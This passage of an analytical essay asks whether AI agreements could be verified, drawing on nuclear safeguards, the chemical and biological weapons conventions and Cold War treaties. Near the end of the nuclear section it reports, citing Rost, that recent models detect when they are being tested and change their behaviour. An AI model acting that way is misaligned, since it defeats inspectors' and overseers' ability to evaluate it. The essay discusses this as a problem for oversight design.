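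The disagreement matters because if satellites made the difference, states that want to limit a new technology need better ways of watching it, but if silos did, states can help by keeping their military systems physically apart from civilian ones.

Military and civilian space systems, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. In the decade after the first satellite, Sputnik, went into orbit in 1957, military and scientific satellites looked different and did few things. American officials thought they could spot a bomb in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons without provision for verification. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces began to depend on satellites for navigation, intelligence and targeting, while businesses used them for shipping and surveying.

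Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It added that inspections might disclose information and create "an unacceptable risk".

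Bad relations alone do not explain these failures. The superpowers signed SALT II in June 1979, while the first round of anti-satellite talks was stalling, and a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987, as the third round began. These comparisons are the most persuasive part of the article, since the governments were the same and mainly the technology differed. What officials wrote at the time should still be read with some caution, because a government that wants to keep a weapon has an incentive to blame verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects the same tactic in debates over AI, where opponents could present every hypothetical evasion as proof that an agreement is unverifiable.

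### Limiting what inspectors see

The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 avoided the problem by having no inspections. They capped the size and tonnage of the great powers' warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it long before it went to sea. The British Admiralty accepted that it might miss small excesses because it expected to notice large ones. This left room for overweight cruisers like those of Italy and Japan.

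The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch quickly to military ones, and conscription let a country expand its army at short notice. Inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War, when the victors imposed them, but Britain would not accept them for itself, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Even disclosure to a friendly country can do harm. British ministers feared that France, on learning of the shortage, would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

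National intelligence was not enough to verify the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, because the missiles were fairly small and travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

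When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators looked for a narrower form of access. The United States proposed inspecting only one production site and devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that came out (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

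Both sides understood that some violations might escape notice under such rules, and they settled for enough transparency to make cheating unattractive. The treaty also ended inspections after a set period, and each side then had to rely on its own intelligence.

Vaynman and Volpe find similar restrictions elsewhere. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The Israel-Egypt peace treaty confined inspectors to certain zones, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where they could go. In eight other cases, states agreed to limit a widely used weapon without cooperative monitoring.

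These methods work because the forbidden object is recognisable, so the guards at Votkinsk did not have to judge what a truck's owner intended to do with its cargo.

### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe predict at the end of their 2023 article that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the software. An inspector would therefore need access to a system's inner workings. Because AI will be part of so many weapons and products, a state that granted this access could expose many other secrets.

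The 29 episodes can't establish this, because the data set deliberately excludes technologies like AI. It leaves out weapon components, support functions such as communications, and the means of production. It also leaves out technologies that enable or improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth. Vaynman and Volpe themselves call AI an enabling technology.

Their reason for the exclusion is good. Most of the omitted technologies are indistinguishable and highly integrated, and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it deserved. States have had little to gain from limiting electricity, for example, so the lack of a treaty on it is poor evidence about what they would do if they came to fear AI. The prediction could still be right, because the danger of exposing secrets doesn't depend on which cases are in the data set, but it is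 a deduction from the theory rather than a finding.

A single rating for AI may also be too coarse. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that a model's inputs, its capabilities, the uses of the system that contains it and its deployment each affect whether observers can tell civilian from military intentions. A cruise missile with AI guidance, for instance, is still recognisable as a cruise missile, whereas a data centre's appearance doesn't reveal its purpose. States could count AI-guided missiles much as they count others, but they would have to examine a missile's software to check whether it chooses its own targets.

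Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. Baker thinks verifying an AI treaty would plausibly resemble verifying a nuclear one, since both involve protecting sensitive information and tracking dual-use items across a whole country. Vaynman and Volpe dispute this sort of comparison in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that nuclear plants are isolated, so inspecting one reveals little about a country's other forces, whereas inspectors verifying limits on AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models.

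An inspection that requires only an inventory of chips exposes fewer secrets than one that requires a copy of the model, but inspectors also learn less about what the model is for.

### Governing behaviour, or marking military systems

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggested in 2023 that states regulate behaviour instead of capability. A treaty might, for example, forbid AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids. Investigators could then examine the damage without inspecting anyone's models, though they would still have to work out who was responsible.

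Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under such a rule on behaviour, states can respond only after the harm has occurred. It therefore has the same weakness as liability when the first violation could be catastrophic. It also does not stop a state from building up the capability and using it all at once.

In the 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for AI in weapons. These might require digital watermarks, dedicated chips, isolated networks, or decision processes that people can follow. They cite the missile silos as a precedent, since deliberate choices about deployment made two uses of the same technology visibly different.

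The precedent supports some of these measures better than others. Silos protected missiles from attack, so each superpower wanted them regardless of what its rival could see. Armed forces might want isolated networks and dedicated hardware for similar security reasons. A watermark would identify the military systems that carry it, but it would not protect them. A state that wanted to cheat could leave it off, and inspectors would then be back to the original problem of searching supposedly civilian systems for military ones.

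Speed is another difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect AI to make it possible to convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months, whereas moving missiles into silos took years of construction.

The proposed cartel also depends on three conditions. The first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work) must not gain an overwhelming advantage over its rivals. States must gain little lasting advantage from blurring the line between civilian and military weapons. The rules must not expose company secrets in ways that compromise members' wider positions. If any of these conditions fails, the incentive to cheat may be too strong for a cartel to form, even though that is when many people would most want an agreement.

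### A rule that ignores purpose

Another option is to ban a technology for all uses, so that inspectors do not have to distinguish civilian from military ones. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles in the interwar years. Inspectors would not have had to tell a lorry from a troop carrier, but the ban would have eliminated civilian lorries too.

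For AI, a rule of this kind would apply to a scarce input or a type of development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities in general while preserving access to current, safe applications. People would lose less than under a ban on lorries because they could keep what they already use, but they would still give up any benefits the halted research might have brought.

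A rule limited to military computing would lack that advantage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes monitoring how much compute each country devotes to military AI, with privacy protections on what it shares. Inspectors would first have to know which computing was military, which is the hardest thing to establish.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American research institute, argues that applying arms control's counting and capping to AI is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a fair objection to counting "AIs" as if they were warheads, but inspectors can count chips and chip factories. NIPP also objects that China is behind in several areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down. Better monitoring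 would not answer that objection, which is about whether the United States should want an agreement.

Daley considers a case in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. An inspector checking this rule would not need to know whether the model was for a bank or an air force. That removes much of the detection problem, but inspectors would still have to distinguish a large training run from a data centre's other work, and a state might split one run among several sites.

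Checking the size of a run could still expose secrets. A monitor might ask for records of chips, the connections between them, network traffic and the training work itself. Daley points out that such records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. They could also show how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the rule could move AI from the dead zone to the zone where exposure is the main difficulty. States have often reached agreements in that zone by restricting inspections.

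Whether it stays there depends partly on how well compute tracks what the parties fear. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and some models gain new abilities without further training by computing for longer when they answer a question. Each such change would push the parties to lower the threshold or ask for more information.

AI may also make that information more revealing. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because states can use the same information for military advantage. A record that looks harmless today may reveal a laboratory's schedule once a better model combines it with satellite images, power consumption and hiring data. Daley expects inspected states to assume their records will be used this way and hand over less, which would leave their rivals less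 certain and more insistent on seeing the rest.

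## How nuclear safeguards make a dual-use material checkable

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, yet most states let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how they use it. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous body within the United Nations system. Its safeguards use inspections and material accounting to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2025, its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

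### One plant, two products

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, while a weapon typically uses about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to separate out the heavier atoms, and the same centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or weapons material.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the heavier atoms leaves seven in 175, or 4%, which is reactor fuel. Removing only 167 more leaves seven in eight, which is close to weapon grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but by the standard formula for enrichment work, a plant that has reached 4% has typically done about three-quarters of the work of reaching 90%, and one that has reached 60% has done about 98%. A lawful stock of fuel can therefore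 greatly shorten breakout time. Reactors raise a similar problem, because some of the uranium in their fuel turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for new fuel or for a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerate inspection of enrichment plants largely because it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces and economy. States still have some secrets to protect, such as the design of their centrifuges.

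Safeguards rules allow some military uses of nuclear material. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, a state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor if it arranges this with the agency and makes no explosives from the material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, from June 2026, noted that the agency was still consulting states that plan such reactors. The exemption lets navies avoid exposing their submarines to inspectors, but it also means that inspectors can't track the material in the usual way.

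### From a declaration to a conclusion

Nuclear safeguards leave plants under national control and check what each state reports, because governments never adopted a 1946 plan for international ownership of the most dangerous plants. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises not to acquire them, partly in exchange for peaceful nuclear assistance. It also signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The state must submit the design of any new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and inspectors later compare the finished building with the design.

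The state keeps its own accounts of the material, which inspectors audit. For each area of a plant, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Plutonium accounts rarely balance exactly, because no measurement is exact. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The accounts could be off by 80 kg, enough for several bombs, even if no one had taken any. The International Atomic Energy Agency usually sets its statistical tests so that measurement error alone triggers an alarm no more than 5% of the time.

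Seals and cameras cover some of what the accounts miss. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records who moved what. If neither shows signs of tampering, inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement without repeating it. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

On site, inspectors count items, measure them and take samples. They have to allow for dummy fuel assemblies, falsified records, and material that a state has borrowed from another plant for the day. Measuring everything would take too long, so they choose items at random. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives two standard detection probabilities, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has emptied four of them. Inspectors must measure 44 containers to have a 90%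 chance of picking at least one of the four, and six to have a 20% chance.

The agency also has to judge the state as a whole. Its analysts work out each plausible route to a bomb, such as diverting spent fuel, reprocessing it secretly at a declared plant and turning the plutonium into metal at a hidden one. They check these routes against everything the agency knows, including commercial satellite images. If they find no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. For 2025 it did so for 75 states, and it was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the necessary inspections. The number still under evaluation suggests that the agency does not draw this conclusion automatically, but a lack of suspicious signs is still weaker evidence than a completed count.

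### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should count as an emergency. This is roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for material lost in manufacturing. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% uranium-235.

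The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. It uses this estimate to set a timeliness goal, the longest it wants a sudden diversion to go unnoticed.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Default timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
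| The same, as oxide or in fresh fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Suppose a store holds 150 kg of uranium-235. In highly enriched oxide, that counts as six significant quantities, and the one-month goal means 12 checks a year. Spread through 3,750 kg of reactor fuel at 4% enrichment, it counts as only two, and one check a year is enough. Inspectors can therefore focus their most frequent visits on a small part of the material.

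The goals are less strict than they look. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could shape it into bomb parts well before the next one, leaving no time for a response. The estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built its workshops and tested the rest of the weapon. Safeguards give much more warning if the state still has to do those things. The agency may also relax the goals for states where it has drawn the broader conclusion, and since 2014 it has written new inspection plans for each state individually.

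### Iraq and the problem of undeclared sites

Before 1991, safeguards concentrated on declared material. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre about every six months. Meanwhile, Iraq worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there and at undeclared sites. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, it also prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

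In the earlier model's terms, the chance of detection was fairly good at declared sites and close to zero elsewhere. The agency responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Some of the new methods, such as wiping surfaces for particles that can reveal undeclared enrichment, needed no new law. The agency put the methods that required more from states into the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts this protocol reports on more activities, including uranium mines, and opens more places to inspectors.

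The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA counted 144 states that had brought it into force by the end of June 2025. For 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in 2024, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

Syria shows how long a gap of this kind can last. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007. According to Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026), the agency reported in September 2026 that its inspectors had found 73 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium metal at a newly declared site in the same province, and it attributed the material to the former Assad government. That is about seven significant quantities, at 10 tonnes each. Natural uranium needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, but this was still a large amount for inspectors to have missed.

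### North Korea and the problem of response

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had reprocessed fuel more often than it admitted and might have much more plutonium. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

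A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium plants under inspection. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only the one remaining day of notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Unlike in Iraq, inspectors had noticed the discrepancy within months, more than a decade before the test, but no penalty or reward changed North Korea's mind. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to the country "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities.

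The agency can't punish anyone itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors report to a board of 35 states, that the board can refer a case to the Security Council, and that only the Council can impose UN sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a step.

### Iran and the loss of monitoring

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspections then confirmed violations, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief.

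The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the agency's reports showed that Iran was complying. Critics of the deal, as Wasil and colleagues recount, thought that it restricted too little and that Iran might still be cheating secretly. But the deal's collapse fits the arithmetic of compliance, since Iran lost R, the reward for keeping the rules, while it was still complying, and then gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges.

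On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. That would contain at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on resuming inspections in Cairo that September, but Iran declared it terminated on November 20. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

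An interim US-Iranian accord in June 2026 seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that it gave inspectors access, but Iranian officials indicated that key sites would stay closed until there was a final deal and an end to sanctions (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By November 19 no inspector had returned to the bombed sites. The quarter's only inspections took place at Bushehr, an undamaged power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Under the default goal of monthly checks, inspectors would have checked the 60% uranium about 17 times since the first attacks.

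Other methods have replaced little of what was lost. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but they can't show what the vehicles carried. The agency does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant, which Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

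Iran says discussions on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this from a state that expects another attack, since an inspection would reveal what survived the last one and where it is. A state that wanted to keep a path to a bomb would also refuse, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the refusal, much as American officials could not in Iraq. The case also weakens the claim that inspecting nuclear plants reveals little of military value, because that is true only while no one is prepared to bomb the plants.

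### Fissile material and chips

Proposals for an AI version of the IAEA usually treat advanced chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Both are physical and come from few suppliers, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory as they track uranium from the enrichment plant. But companies have already sold millions of data-centre chips. Inspectors would have to reconstruct where those went, as they tried to do with the plutonium North Korea made before inspections began.

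A compute threshold for AI is much less stable than the IAEA's significant quantities for nuclear material. Those quantities depend largely on physics, and the agency's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give identical figures. A compute threshold has to change as developers learn to do more with the same amount of compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, the threshold would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level within ten years to keep covering that ability.

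A count of chips also leaves out how long they run. If we ignore communication losses, 1,000 chips running for 300 days can do the same amount of computation as 10,000 running for 30. An inspector can learn a lot from the size of a uranium stock, but with chips also needs to know how long they ran and what workloads they ran.

Breakout is quicker in one respect, because the owner of a lawful data centre can switch it to a forbidden training run by changing the software, without converting the chips. The run may then take weeks or months, which gives inspectors time to notice it, but they get no such time if the violator misuses an existing model. There is also less physical evidence, because an ordinary chip keeps no lasting record of its past computations, whereas enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later.

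The comparison with AI is weakest for model weights, because they can be copied. Material accounting works because removing uranium from a site leaves less of it there. A thief who copies a file of model weights leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors could apply material accounting to chips, but not to the models that run on them.

The number of sites is a smaller obstacle. The agency's roughly 3,000 verifications in 2024 covered over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. An AI inspectorate that checked only data centres large enough for frontier training might well have fewer sites to visit. The number would grow if smaller centres could pool their work over a network, or if useful training came to need less compute.

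Private companies run nuclear power stations in several countries, and the state is responsible for them under its safeguards agreement, so private ownership isn't a fundamental difference between nuclear power and AI. AI companies do have more to lose from an inspection, because their lead over rivals may depend on methods that a well-informed inspector could learn, whereas power stations mostly sell the same electricity.

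The worst mismatch is political, because nuclear safeguards largely exempt the two states that an AI agreement would most need to bind, the United States and China. Both are among the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises (the others are France, Russia and the United Kingdom), where the agency applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on particular facilities or items. The United States and China also hold vetoes in the Security Council, the agency's usual route to enforcement, so either could block action against itself.

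The START treaties between the United States and Russia are a closer precedent, since each power let the other inspect its nuclear forces. But their inspectors counted weapons, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden computation. The access was also fragile. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the latest of these treaties, in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

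### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of such an agency the next month. Wasil and colleagues draw lessons from the nuclear case mostly about how to design institutions. They recommend strong inspection powers, technical expertise and benefits for members. They also note that the IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and fills the rest by election. Their recommendations are sensible for any inspectorate, but they leave open whether inspectors could detect a state breaking an AI rule.

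Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI development to levels that nuclear arms control has managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up a verification system early, even if it was incomplete, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The history of safeguards supports starting early, because the IAEA already had inspectors, agreements and a board when Iraq's programme was discovered. Even so, the Additional Protocol took another six years, and dozens of states have yet to accept it. If an AI regime took as long to fix a known weakness, the models it was checking would probably be out of use by then.

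The sceptical objections from Vaynman and Volpe, and from NIPP, count more against inspecting models than against counting chips. Oversight depends on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. The paper also compares six governance arrangements, including the IAEA, but acknowledges that the comparison can't establish that greater capability makes oversight fail, because the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions. The point about testing does not depend on that comparison. A uranium sample gives the same reading whether or not it comes from an inspection, so a nuclear inspector has to worry about deception only by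 people. An AI inspector who tests what a model can do may also have to worry about deception by the model, which is a good reason to base as much of an agreement as possible on chips, power and running time.

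## Why chemical weapons are inspected and biological weapons are not

The chemical and biological industries have far more sites than the nuclear industry, and their companies guard more trade secrets, so they make a closer comparison with AI. Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. International inspectors regularly visit chemical plants to check compliance with the chemical weapons treaty. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the most serious attempt to add them collapsed in 2001.

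### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is a chemical weapon in an army's barrel bomb but not at a waterworks. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies much the same test to germs and toxins. Specialists call this test the general purpose criterion.

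This kind of ban does not go out of date. *The BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), one of Richard Guthrie's regular reports on the biological talks, notes that the criterion covers even undiscovered pathogens. The chemical version would also cover the unfamiliar molecules from the drug company's reversed search if anyone made them as weapons.

Inspectors rely heavily on the type and quantity of chemicals at a site because they can't observe intent. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not plausibly need ten tonnes.

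### Schedules, thresholds and routine inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks whether the chemical convention's 193 members comply with it. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. Companies report their activities to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. The OPCW can then carry out routine inspections of larger users and producers.

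| Category | Examples | Civilian use | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | Any amount at a declared site; a country may hold one tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Moderate | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large | 200 tonnes |
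| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | Very large | 200 tonnes |

The last row covers plants that make unlisted chemicals because they could often make ingredients for weapons too. Inspectors check whether a plant matches its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

Unlike the general purpose criterion, the schedules go out of date. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule, and Schedule 1 did not cover such agents until 2020. The convention already banned their use as weapons, but it did not require anyone to report making small amounts of them.

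The OPCW's budget provides for 241 industry inspections in 2027. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed this return to an earlier level. With roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, the average site would be inspected about once in 20 years, although the OPCW visits riskier sites more often. Even if every inspection were certain to expose a violation, the yearly chance of detection, p, would be only about 0.05. By the earlier formula, inspections at that rate would deter a year-long violation only if the reward for compliance and the sanction together were at least 19 times the gain. A determined state would probably use an undeclared site anyway. Routine inspections do more to make commercial plants a risky place to produce weapons than to deter such a state.

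### Managed access and challenge inspections

A chemical company may want to hide a recipe, a catalyst or the volume it sells. Under the convention's rules on managed access, the inspected state can limit what inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer their concerns in another way. Staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and may limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The OPCW's software can compare a sample with its own library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so an inspector can find sarin without learning the formula of a new pesticide.

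These rules apply to challenge inspections, and routine visits use similar precautions. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. Wasil and colleagues explain that the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state can still keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That is long enough to move documents and perhaps some equipment, though chemical residues are harder to remove.

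No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A state that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can tell how many.

### What chemical inspectors have achieved

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. With that, OPCW members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,300 tonnes they had declared, under the organization's supervision. The inspectors' task was relatively easy because the weapons were physical objects whose owners had agreed to give them up.

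Syria was a harder case. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine, which the convention's schedules do not list. OPCW investigators documented attacks and attributed several to the Syrian air force. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia shielded it in the UN Security Council. The impasse ended only after rebels overthrew the Assad government in December 2024. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported that the OPCW restored those rights in July.

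In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW did not open an investigation. It called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated", according to Wasil and colleagues.

The OPCW, which inspects chemical weapons, also depends on its members' money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that it lacked a quarter of its annual €83 million budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and work to destroy banned munitions in Syria may also stop. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) adds that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate that relied on one leading power for much of its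 budget would be open to the same pressure.

### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the OPCW. Members are supposed to pass national laws, consult one another about suspicions and report yearly on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence work and vaccine plants. A member can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues counted three full-time staff in the unit that supports the convention.

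The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments and also its worst violator. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Soviet Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned the programme's full extent from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

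Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Soviet programme went undetected because the convention lacked robust verification. This is probably right, but the West did have warnings. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and other countries had no way to settle the matter. After Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw very large fermentation tanks and chambers for testing explosive releases, and their hosts gave peaceful explanations for both. Inspectors would have made the programme harder to run, but they might have needed a defector to tell them where to go and how to interpret what they saw.

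### The protocol that failed in 2001

During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped.

American officials gave two main reasons for opposing biological weapons inspections. Ambassador Donald Mahley, quoted by Wasil and colleagues, said that a violator could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Officials also feared that visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

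So they thought the protocol was both too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for everyone else. These complaints are consistent, because more thorough visits would have answered Mahley's objection but exposed more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this situation the dead zone, and they rate biological technology as having been in it since 1953. Supporters of the protocol could reply that even weak inspections make cheating harder.

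### The talks in 2026

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it and encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report's text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because the group decides by consensus and agreement on each part lapses if delegates can't agree on the whole report.

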